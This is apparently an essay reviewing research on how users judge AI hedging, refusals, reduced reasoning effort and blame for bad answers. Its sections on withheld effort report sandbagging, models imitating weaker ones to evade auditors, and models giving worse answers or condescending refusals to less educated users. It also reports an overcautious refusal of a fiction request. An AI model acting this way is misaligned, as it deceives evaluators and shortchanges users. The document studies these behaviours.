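Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, allows models to decline. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so it can be read as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, got the most questions right but had a lower net score of 46. The rest of this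 comparison follows from those figures, with rounding:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

People who can easily check an answer may prefer Claude Fable 5.1, which got more questions right, while those who will act on an answer without checking it may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which gave far fewer wrong ones. But users may be less satisfied with the more cautious model. If we apply the satisfaction ratings from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues and count every partial or missing answer as a refusal without a reason, Claude Fable 5.1 would average about 3.3 out of 5 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 2.8.

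That calculation is only an illustration. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so both models would probably decline to answer and make mistakes less often in everyday use. The benchmark also counts partial answers together with questions the model did not attempt, so a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model tells users when it can't answer.

### Telling caution from evasion

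To tell justified caution from evasion, a user needs to know how likely a full answer was to be correct, and a model's wording is a poor guide to this. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the confidence models express in writing often does not match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier findings that models tend to favour decisive answers over hedged ones and choose their hedging words inconsistently. In one study it cites, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

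Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability, following restrictions on medical advice or trying to seem human. In fact, the researchers had added the hedges at random. The question implied a reason, so participants might not have come up with one unprompted, but their answers show that people can read the same phrase as honest or evasive.

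Grush (2026) described Claude as increasingly preachy and resistant in *I used to love Claude*, a July column for Android Authority. Claude had refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims. When Grush sent the same prompts to the same model, Sonnet 5, in a new chat, it wrote the story without objection. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety rules. The second attempt shows that the model did not always refuse these prompts, but two attempts cannot show whether refusals had become more common. Grush also found fewer problems with the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but did not report sending them the same prompts.

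Each experiment took place in a single session and compared different groups or different answers, so none followed people while an assistant changed how much it hedged or refused. Such changes have happened. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the drop may reflect differences between providers. The counts also don't measure whether users noticed.

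In a better experiment, people would use an assistant for several weeks, and it would start hedging more halfway through. For one group, the extra hedges would appear mainly on answers likely to be wrong, and for another they would appear at random. A third group would see no change. If people can tell caution from evasion, the first two groups should both notice the extra hedging, but the second should be more likely to say that the assistant has got worse.

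## Withheld effort

When an AI system withholds effort, it gives a worse answer than it could have, but the answer reads like any other. A user can react to the wording of a hedge or a refusal, but to notice withheld effort, they would have to compare the answer with a better one that the system didn't write.

Let $q$ be the quality of the answer a user gets, and $q^*$ the quality of the best answer the same system could have given. The loss from withheld effort is

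$$w = q^* - q.$$

Someone who knows the subject can estimate an answer's quality, $q$, but the text doesn't show $q^*$, the best quality the system could have achieved. A bad answer from a system at its limit therefore looks the same as one from a system that could have done much better. Falling somewhat short of $q^*$ is often reasonable, since few people would wait ten minutes for a slightly better soup recipe.

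### One reply with four possible causes

Suppose that a tenant pastes a 12-page lease into an assistant and asks whether it contains anything unusual. The assistant replies: "This looks like a standard lease. The deposit, rent and notice terms are normal, and nothing stands out." Four situations could produce exactly this text:

| Situation | What the lease contains | The same question at the highest effort | Loss $w$ |
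|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Nothing unusual | Same reply | None |
| Low effort setting | A clause on page 9 that makes the tenant pay for roof repairs | The reply mentions the clause | Positive |
| Lack of ability | The same clause | Same reply | None |
| Sandbagging | The same clause | Perhaps the same reply, although the model points out such clauses in other conversations | Positive |

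The reply is good in the first situation and equally bad in the other three. A tenant can detect the second by asking again at a higher effort level. If the reply stays the same, the other three remain possible. Asking directly about repairs might lead a sandbagging model to mention the clause, but it would also help a weak model find it.

### Waiting time, length and visible reasoning

Users who can't see the better answer may go by signs of work, such as how long the assistant took, how much it wrote and whether it showed its reasoning.

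People valued visible work long before chatbots. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, found that people can prefer a site that makes them wait while it displays its work to one that returns identical results at once. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, people in those experiments valued the service no more when it actually searched more sites, and with the display running, they tended to value it less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds. They were responding to the display, which need not match the work actually done.

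Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, found something similar with GPT-4o. Their software held back the first word of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and 240 people used it for writing or advice tasks. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. These differences were small, and the delay did not measurably affect trust or how people used the assistant. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 thought it meant the AI was thinking or processing, though the delay was artificial.

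Slow replies can also make users think less of a system. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that virtual agents (computer-generated characters that people converse with) seemed less competent when they took longer to reply. The longest delay was only 6.5 seconds, but people may expect a character to reply at the pace of ordinary conversation.

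The strongest evidence on how delivery affects votes comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of asking the model again. A replay typically took 0.3 seconds, while a new answer appeared piece by piece over about 4 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it was replayed. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call the replayed text superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

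Visitors may have thought that less work went into a replay, or they may have found text easier to follow when it appeared gradually. The votes can't separate these explanations. Many prompts were also trivial, such as requests for the capital of France, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers the site could have replayed.

Extra time after an answer had started to appear did little to improve its chance of winning. In 324,029 conversations on the site, Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. These delays came from busy servers, so a longer wait did not mean that the model had done more work.

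In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced "Fast answers", which speed up replies to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. Users who judge effort by speed could mistake these faster replies for careless ones, even if the answers are no worse.

There is less evidence on length. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred an objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. The reply about the lease would probably seem more careful if it covered ten ordinary clauses, even if it still left out the one about the roof.

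Visible reasoning looks like a more direct sign of effort. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the open model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The paper's accuracy figures imply these rates:

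| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones and increased correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%. These results are more favourable to the full reasoning than the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them, but the differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning, and a summary helped less in this experiment.

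People also seem to pay little attention to how much reasoning an AI shows. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants agreed with the AI in 88.7% of cases with no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. The difference between brief and extensive reasoning was not statistically significant. If this holds for chatbots, a provider could shorten the reasoning considerably without making users more suspicious of the answers.

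*Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a brain icon, together with phrases such as "I believe", strengthened people's sense that a chatbot was behaving as expected.

### Lower effort that users preferred

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, collected votes on different effort levels of one model. On its Showdown site, people compare two answers in the course of their own conversations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* gives GPT-5's rank at three levels of reasoning effort, where 1 is best:

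| Effort level | All prompts, adjusted for style | All prompts, unadjusted | Coding prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 21 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

The last two columns rank a smaller set of models, so only the order within each column matters. Users ranked low effort above medium and medium above high, except that low and medium tied when Scale AI did not adjust for style. The chat-tuned version of GPT-5, which did not use extended reasoning, tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking.

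Other benchmarks suggested that high effort should have ranked first. But people vote for the answer they like, and Scale AI did not check which answers were correct. Extra reasoning may have made answers more accurate but less pleasant to read. It may also have made no difference on many everyday questions, in which case users got equally good answers at low effort.

OpenAI has reduced the reasoning that free ChatGPT users get by default. Until December 11, 2025, ChatGPT automatically passed some of their questions to its slower Thinking model. From that day, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. A tenant who didn't know about the menu and asked about the same lease before and after the change could have received a less careful reading the second time.

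OpenAI said it made this change "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued instead that people have learned to expect faster services to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. Citing WIRED, the article reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of users, including subscribers on a $5 plan.

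On January 10, 2026, OpenAI also shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings, Standard and Light, because it had found that users preferred faster responses. It shortened the Extended setting by mistake and did not restore it until February 4. For those 25 days, users who had chosen Extended for its longer thinking time got less than before, though the setting's label had not changed.

A preference for speed is weak evidence that people don't mind lower quality, because they notice the wait but never see the better answer. Usage figures have the same bias. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. A provider that relies on such figures could keep lowering effort until answers were bad enough to drive people away.

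Some users track how long a model spends thinking. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, one user wrote that the time for similar tasks at a "Heavy Thinking" setting had dropped from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15. The user concluded that the model had either become faster or was reasoning less, two explanations that thinking time alone cannot distinguish.

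In the thread *Model selection not being honored*, a user who had selected GPT-5.2 Thinking suspected that the Instant model was answering instead, mostly on translations, grammar fixes and style rewrites. The thread also contains a complaint that quality drops noticeably when this happens. But the Thinking model might itself think only briefly on such easy tasks, so a quick reply does not prove a switch.

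### Lower effort that users complained about

Claude Code's users reacted differently. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the program's default effort from high to medium and explained why in a message inside the product. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and users reached their usage limits faster.

Soon afterwards, users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium default. After further complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The earliest reports can't be explained by the later Claude Code faults, the first of which began on March 26.

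Most people leave defaults alone, so users who kept medium effort were not necessarily satisfied with it. Some may have noticed worse results without connecting them to the setting. Medium effort may have been enough for others' work, while a smaller group with harder tasks may have written most of the complaints.

The message may also have caused some complaints. Users who had read that the model now thought less could blame that for their next bad answer, though they would have had some bad answers at high effort too. Anthropic's tests did find medium effort slightly worse, so users were right that answers had become worse, but it is unknown whether they would have noticed without the message.

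Users may nevertheless notice low effort more easily in a coding agent than in chat. An agent takes many steps to read files, edit them and run programs. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$ and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. Suppose lower effort cuts $p$ from 99% to 98%. The success rate falls by one percentage point for a single reply, but from about 61% to 36% over 50 steps. The actual loss would be smaller because real agents often recover from mistakes. Failed tests and broken programs also give users evidence of errors that a fluent paragraph does not.

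The kind of work, such as answering in a chat or acting as an agent, matters more than the subject of the question. On Showdown, users ranked low effort first for coding prompts too, but Scale AI cautions that coding questions in a chat may not resemble an agent's work. Someone who asks for a short piece of code may vote on how it looks and never run it. A fair comparison would randomly assign effort levels to agents on real projects, without telling users which level they had.

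### Worse answers for some users

Sometimes a model gives one person a worse answer than it gives another person who asks the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those given without a biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have since replaced.

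On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker, and accuracy fell most when the user was both. On science questions, low education had a weaker effect, which was not significant for GPT-4. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village.

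A user could see these refusals, but could not see that a model had given a wrong answer in place of a right one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that earlier researchers called this behaviour "sandbagging", meaning that a model endorses misconceptions when a user seems less educated. They suspect it comes from biased training data and from human raters who reward answers that match their own beliefs. The biographies were often caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question, so the experiment may exaggerate what ordinary users experienced.

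The result is still reported as news. Cohn, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, calls it new research but describes the same three models. There appears to be no published retest of the effect of education on the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Weak vocabulary, organisation and development of ideas in the requests carried over into the answers, but spelling and grammar mistakes hardly did. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency by one point on a four-point scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

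An AI model graded those answers, and its grades matched human ones only moderately well. Some of the worse answers may also come from misunderstanding rather than withheld effort, because a badly organised request can lose information. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the meaning constant, and people who checked 100 translations rated how well they preserved the meaning at 4.13 out of 5.

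How a model learns about the user may also affect the quality of its answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia. When the user stated that he was Black, the completions were less similar to the original text. When the request was in African American dialect but did not mention race, the completions were slightly closer to the original than with standard English. The study did not test education, and similarity to Wikipedia is a narrow measure of quality.

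Other gaps reflect missing ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. If a model would give American and Ethiopian users the same wrong answer about Ethiopia, it is not withholding effort from the Ethiopian users.

People who get worse answers because of who they seem to be would struggle to notice. They see only their own conversations, and if their answers were worse from the start, they have no better ones to compare them with. Those with less education or weaker English may also find it harder to check an answer. The best check is to send the same question from an account with no information about them, but it would take hundreds of questions to establish a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy.

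### Deliberate underperformance

Research on sandbagging mostly concerns models that might hide dangerous abilities from the people who test them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated ability on an evaluation. The paper borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a list of four-option questions will guess about 25% correctly, so a person who scores far lower must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

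The method needs many questions with known answers, so a tenant with one lease and no answer key can't use it. A model that guesses at random has a 5.6% chance of getting ten four-option questions wrong in a row ($0.75^{10}$). On 50 questions, it would score seven or fewer about 4.5% of the time. The test also detects only models that avoid the right answer. Small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead, as the paper's subtitle states.

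Specialists also find withheld effort hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models that imitated weaker ones evaded auditors who could examine only the models' outputs.

There appears to be no study of whether ordinary users can recognise deliberate underperformance. In the closest experiments, Jones and colleagues used a model instructed to argue for wrong answers, and Zheng and colleagues used a chatbot that gave deliberately vague replies. Neither team tested whether people could tell that the system could do better.

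## Whom users blame

Suppose the tenant who asked about the lease later gets a bill for roof repairs and finds the clause on page 9, although the assistant had written that nothing stood out. The tenant might blame themselves for not asking about repairs, the model for being unable to read contracts, or the company for cutting corners to save money. What the tenant does next depends on which explanation they believe.

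"I should have asked about repairs" is a causal explanation of why the answer was bad. "The company is cutting corners" also contains moral blame, the judgement that someone did wrong. People can hold one without the other. The tenant may accept that a more specific question would have brought up the clause and still blame the company for selling an assistant that skims leases without warning. They may also conclude that the model failed and blame nobody, as most people do when a light bulb burns out.

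### How people explain success and failure

Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, deals with how people explain events. It grew out of work by Fritz Heider, Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Harold Kelley. It distinguishes internal explanations, which involve something about the person, such as ability or effort, from external ones, which involve other people, tools or circumstances. Kelley proposed that people explain an outcome by looking for whatever varies with it. If a prompt that worked in May fails in June, and other people's prompts have started failing too, the service is a more likely cause than the wording. The wording is the more likely cause if the prompt has never worked but a colleague's version does. Many chatbot users can't make these comparisons because they have only one answer to one prompt.

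Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame other people or circumstances for failure. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, give the example of students who attribute a pass to their own ability and a fail to an unfair test. Such explanations protect self-esteem and reputation, but they can also be correct. A programmer whose last hundred prompts worked has good reason to look for an outside cause when the next one fails.

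Serenko and Cocosila, citing Moon and Nass (1998), say that people tend to blame computers for their own mistakes. In *When the robot criticizes you*, a robot taught 63 people a physical motion and then told them how well they had reproduced it. Those who got a bad evaluation tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who got a good one took the credit themselves. But the robot evaluated people as well as teaching them, and people may resent criticism more than an unhelpful answer.

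Two other small experiments did not find a clear bias. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app as their teammate. Regardless of how the students had done, the researchers then told some that they had come first out of 74 players and others that they had come 68th. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much control they felt they had during the hunt, or in how far they thought the app had acted deliberately. The difference in control came close to significance, in the direction that self-serving bias would predict. Neither question was about who was to blame, and 31 people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

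Serenko and Cocosila asked 30 students to imagine using the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. In some scenarios the user called up the assistant to search the help menu, and in others the assistant appeared uninvited with a tip. Participants leaned towards blaming themselves when a search failed and the assistant when an uninvited tip was useless. Serenko and Cocosila present this as a finding, but neither difference was statistically significant. The idea is still worth testing on chatbots, because someone who types a question starts the exchange, as with the help menu, while an agent working alone on a long job takes many steps the user did not ask for.

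### What a chatbot changes

Chatbots give people new reasons to blame both themselves and the machine. Users write the prompt, so they could always have written a better one. Someone who gets a wrong total from a calculator can check which keys they pressed, but chatbot users have no list of rules for checking whether a prompt was good enough. The chatbot also writes in the first person, apologises and gives reasons, so users can easily think of it as someone who could have tried harder.

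Some evidence suggests that people blame an AI more when it seems more human. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises an experiment in which participants read about real cases such as racist photo tagging. Some descriptions gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who saw the AI's mind as more human-like tended to blame it more and, when they had to divide the blame, to assign less of it to the company. If this holds for ordinary bad answers, a provider that gives its assistant a strong personality may deflect some criticism from itself.

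Whom people blame also depends on how much the AI decides for itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which people read short stories where a human and an AI both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each one's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully or neither.

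| Story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack (first experiment) | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| The same story, with new participants | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The human tells the AI to hack | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The AI decides both to get money and to hack | 73.2 | 49.4 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 25.3 | 93.8 |

Participants blamed whoever chose the illegal method. When the human ordered the hacking, they blamed the human more, even though the AI carried it out. In that story, they rated the AI's causal role at 62.2, about 15 points above its blame, while the human's two ratings were much closer together.

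In most real cases, the third party is the company that made the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. Splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plan had a similar effect. In the version where the human asked only for money, blame on the human dropped from 49.7 to 28.2. Participants shifted blame from one party to another even though the separate scales did not require it. Users may likewise blame themselves less once they learn how many parts of a hosted service could have caused a bad answer.

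These stories are about crime, however, and a bad answer is usually just disappointing. A user who asks an AI to "make money" has done nothing wrong by leaving the method open. But when a user asks it to "write something about my trip" and the result is dull, the vague request is an obvious explanation. A loose instruction can therefore excuse a user from moral blame for a crime but still count against them as a causal explanation for a bad answer.

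### Company, model or user

The most detailed evidence about chatbots comes from *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulative answers. Each participant read 11 pairs of answers to the same request. One answer in each pair contained a manipulative tactic based on a real incident, such as flattery, an unrequested product recommendation or needless length, and the other did not. The researchers did not tell participants this beforehand. Participants said whether anything felt manipulative, which answer they preferred, what a user could do about it and who was responsible.

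In one scenario, the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number. Of the 34 participants, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user, and 2 blamed nobody. In another, the chatbot cited academic references that were probably invented, and 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Half as many participants blamed the company as in the first scenario, but the two-person gap between the model and the company means little.

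According to Shi and colleagues, whom participants blamed depended on whether they saw a tactic as deliberate. Those who noticed a tactic and took it for deception often attributed it to a design decision, which only people can make. One said that the company had intentionally made the model behave this way. Participants who missed a tactic, or who found it normal for a chatbot, more often held the model or the user responsible. One attributed it to "the LLM's nature to respond to input". An invented reference looks like a malfunction because it is hard to see how the company would gain from it, whereas a fake licence makes the product seem more valuable.

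This account fits the interviews, but they do not establish which came first. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be quicker to see a tactic as deliberate. The paper also does not report how often participants changed their minds about who was responsible after recognising a tactic. A study could test the idea directly by telling some people that a behaviour was intended and others that it was a bug.

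If the account is right, it should apply more to complaints about lower effort than to complaints about factual errors. A shorter answer saves the provider money, so users can easily imagine a motive for it, as many Claude Code users did in 2026. The provider gains nothing from getting a date wrong. Users could therefore be much angrier at the company about one fault than about another that harms them equally.

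Some participants did not blame a single party. One could say only that the answer felt wrong. Another thought the company and the model shared responsibility, but that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". A general warning that an AI can make mistakes may therefore shift some blame away from the company, even though it does not help the user find the mistake.

Few people blamed the user. The highest number Shi and colleagues report is six, in a scenario where the chatbot flattered someone by guessing that they had a very high IQ. One participant argued that users are partly responsible because they "just blindly trust" the model, which is a criticism of how people read answers rather than how they ask for them.

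### Vague prompts

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented chats in which an AI behaved badly. In one, a person asked for help with a holiday in Hawaii, and the AI recommended a hotel inside a volcano and described a rare species of flying dog. In every scenario, some participants found fault with the person in the chat. More experienced AI users often pointed to poor prompting. One said the person in the chat had not set "clear parameters" for what she wanted.

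Some of those who criticised the AI in the Hawaii chat said that it should have followed up on the vague request. They could agree with the experienced users that the problem came from a prompt with too little detail, yet still think it was the AI's job to fix that. Others blamed the AI's programmers, reasoning that whatever it does comes from them.

Banks does not report how many participants blamed the prompt or how the experienced ones differed from the rest, so the link with experience is only an impression from the interviews. Frequent chatbot users could be more likely to blame the prompt because they have seen better prompts produce better answers, and they may also enjoy spotting a beginner's mistake. But in the study of Office assistants, participants who had been in similar situations before gave the assistant more of the credit for success and more of the blame for failure.

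In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation; in another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman; in the third, it cited an article that didn't exist. Participants then described in their own words how they would react to each mistake. In about 12% of the comments on the wrong time, they attributed the mistake to the user's input or behaviour, as they did in 10% of those on the biased advice and 4% of those on the invented article.

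This order makes sense because Alice might have forgotten to mention a time zone, but hardly any wording of a request for a reference would justify making one up. Even for the wrong time, only about one comment in eight faulted the user. The researchers did not ask everyone to name a cause, and many comments were about trust or how serious the mistake was. More people might have mentioned the input if the researchers had asked them why the mistake happened.

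Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. The average rating was only 2.5 out of 7. The most common reasons were that a chatbot is just a program, that people control it and that it has no consciousness. These participants could say that the chatbot had made a mistake and still think it made little sense to blame it. People who say "ChatGPT got it wrong" may therefore be reporting an error without blaming ChatGPT.

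The study mainly compared apologies, and its results suggest that a chatbot can influence where people look for the cause of a mistake. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake, for example by saying that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone. For the biased advice, they preferred one that acknowledged the harm. The explanation in that case mentioned bias in the training data, and some people saw it as an excuse. Across all three mistakes, 12% of the reasons for rejecting an explanation mentioned excuses or blame-shifting.

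The researchers wrote those explanations. A real chatbot generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, usually without any record of what went wrong. If it apologises and calls the request unclear, the user may believe it. The study did not test whether an apology changes whom people blame.

### When the AI cannot take the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to harm, such as one about an AI agent that deleted a business's data and one about a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. They divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers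 then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They blamed the AI in 37% of verdicts on the deleted data but only 16% of those on the fake kidnapping. One participant, who assigned the AI 35% of the fault for deleting the files, added that it could delete them only if the company's settings allowed it.

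The results look very different from the high blame ratings in the hacking stories, but the tasks differed too. The jurors had to divide a fixed total of blame and could assign some of it to a company. They had also learned a legal definition of fault, which depends on things like reasonable care. In the hacking stories, the AI chose to commit a crime. How much people blame an AI therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask.

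To see where the AI's share went, Nguyen and colleagues used two points of comparison. One assumes that the company should take over all of it, as an employer does for an employee. By that standard, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%). The other assumes that everyone's share simply grows in proportion. If $s_j$ is the share that party $j$ had at first and $a$ is the AI's share, the new share should be

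$$\tilde s_j = \frac{100\,s_j}{100-a}.$$

Three participants started from the same verdict on a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second verdict, another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second verdict, a third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

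The first juror gave the whole 15% to the company, and the second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares by more than a proportional increase would and lowered the company's, although nothing about the case had changed. Jurors shifted this kind of extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

The 27% is better evidence of a tendency to blame people rather than companies, because simple rescaling produces much of the 73%. In these stories the victim and the user were different people, but someone who acts on a bad answer from their own chatbot is both. If people reason about their own case as these jurors did, they could take on blame shifted from the AI as users or as victims, but the experiment did not test this.

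The jurors also didn't blame the AI much more if they thought of AI systems as human-like. Blame had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 with their views of an AI's capacity to plan and to feel, and both could be due to chance. The jurors were rating the AI systems they used themselves, not the ones in the stories, so this doesn't contradict the experiment with human-like descriptions.

### Do users blame themselves?

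The studies do not support the claim that users generally blame themselves for bad answers. In the two scenarios that Shi and colleagues break down, 2 of 34 people blamed the user. In comments on Alice's chats, the share was 4% to 12%. Self-blame may be more common when the user started the exchange and the request could plausibly have caused the mistake, but there is little evidence for this.

All these figures come from people judging someone else. An outsider can see that a prompt leaves out the budget or the dates, but it may look clear to the person who wrote it, who knows what they meant. Criticising a stranger's prompt also has no downside for the critic, and can flatter them by implying that they would have done better. An experienced user who faults the woman in an invented chat might well blame the model for the same failure in their own. If so, the studies overstate how much users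 blame themselves.

They could also understate it. Users know things that no observer can see, such as that they typed the request in ten seconds on a train or left out an awkward detail. People who think they are bad with technology may assume that a failure is their fault. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants who knew little about AI did doubt their own judgement, and one said they would immediately assume that the AI was right. But a person who assumes this has not recognised that a bad answer is bad, so they are not blaming themselves for it.

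Forum complaints also can't establish whom users usually blame, because they make self-blame look rarer than it is. Someone who blames their own prompt has little reason to post, so most posts come from people who blame the model or the company.

Conversation logs show people rewriting their prompts, and in the WildChat study the most fluent users did this a great deal. This does not mean that they blame themselves for bad answers, because the prompt is often the only thing they can change. They have no access to the model's weights or the provider's servers.

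Success after rewording a prompt is also weak evidence that the wording was the problem. Suppose a question gets a good answer 70% of the time however the user words it. Of the users who get a bad answer and reword the question, 70% will get a good answer next, and many will conclude that the rewording fixed it. They may then start adding phrases, such as "think carefully", that have no effect. To check whether the wording mattered, they would have to resend the original prompt several times, each time in a new chat. The Android Authority columnist whose story Claude had refused to write tried this once, and the original prompts worked.

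In a direct test, researchers would follow people through their own tasks and secretly lower the quality of some answers, for instance by reducing the reasoning effort. Right after each disappointing answer, before trying again, participants would say what caused it and whether anyone was to blame. Other people would read the same conversations and answer the same questions. Because the researchers would know which answers they had made worse, they could measure how often users wrongly blamed themselves. Comparing the two groups would show how much people's views change when the failure happens to someone else.

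### What people do next

An explanation matters in practice because it suggests a remedy, and the wrong explanation can lead people to the wrong one:

| What the user thinks | Likely next step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "My prompt was vague" | Reword it | A fault in the service goes unreported |
| "This model can't do it" | Switch to another model or do the task by hand | The same model might have managed with a clearer prompt or more effort |
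| "The company changed something" | Report it, complain or cancel | The user waits for a repair when rewording would have worked |
| "It was bad luck" | Try again | A lasting decline looks like a series of accidents |

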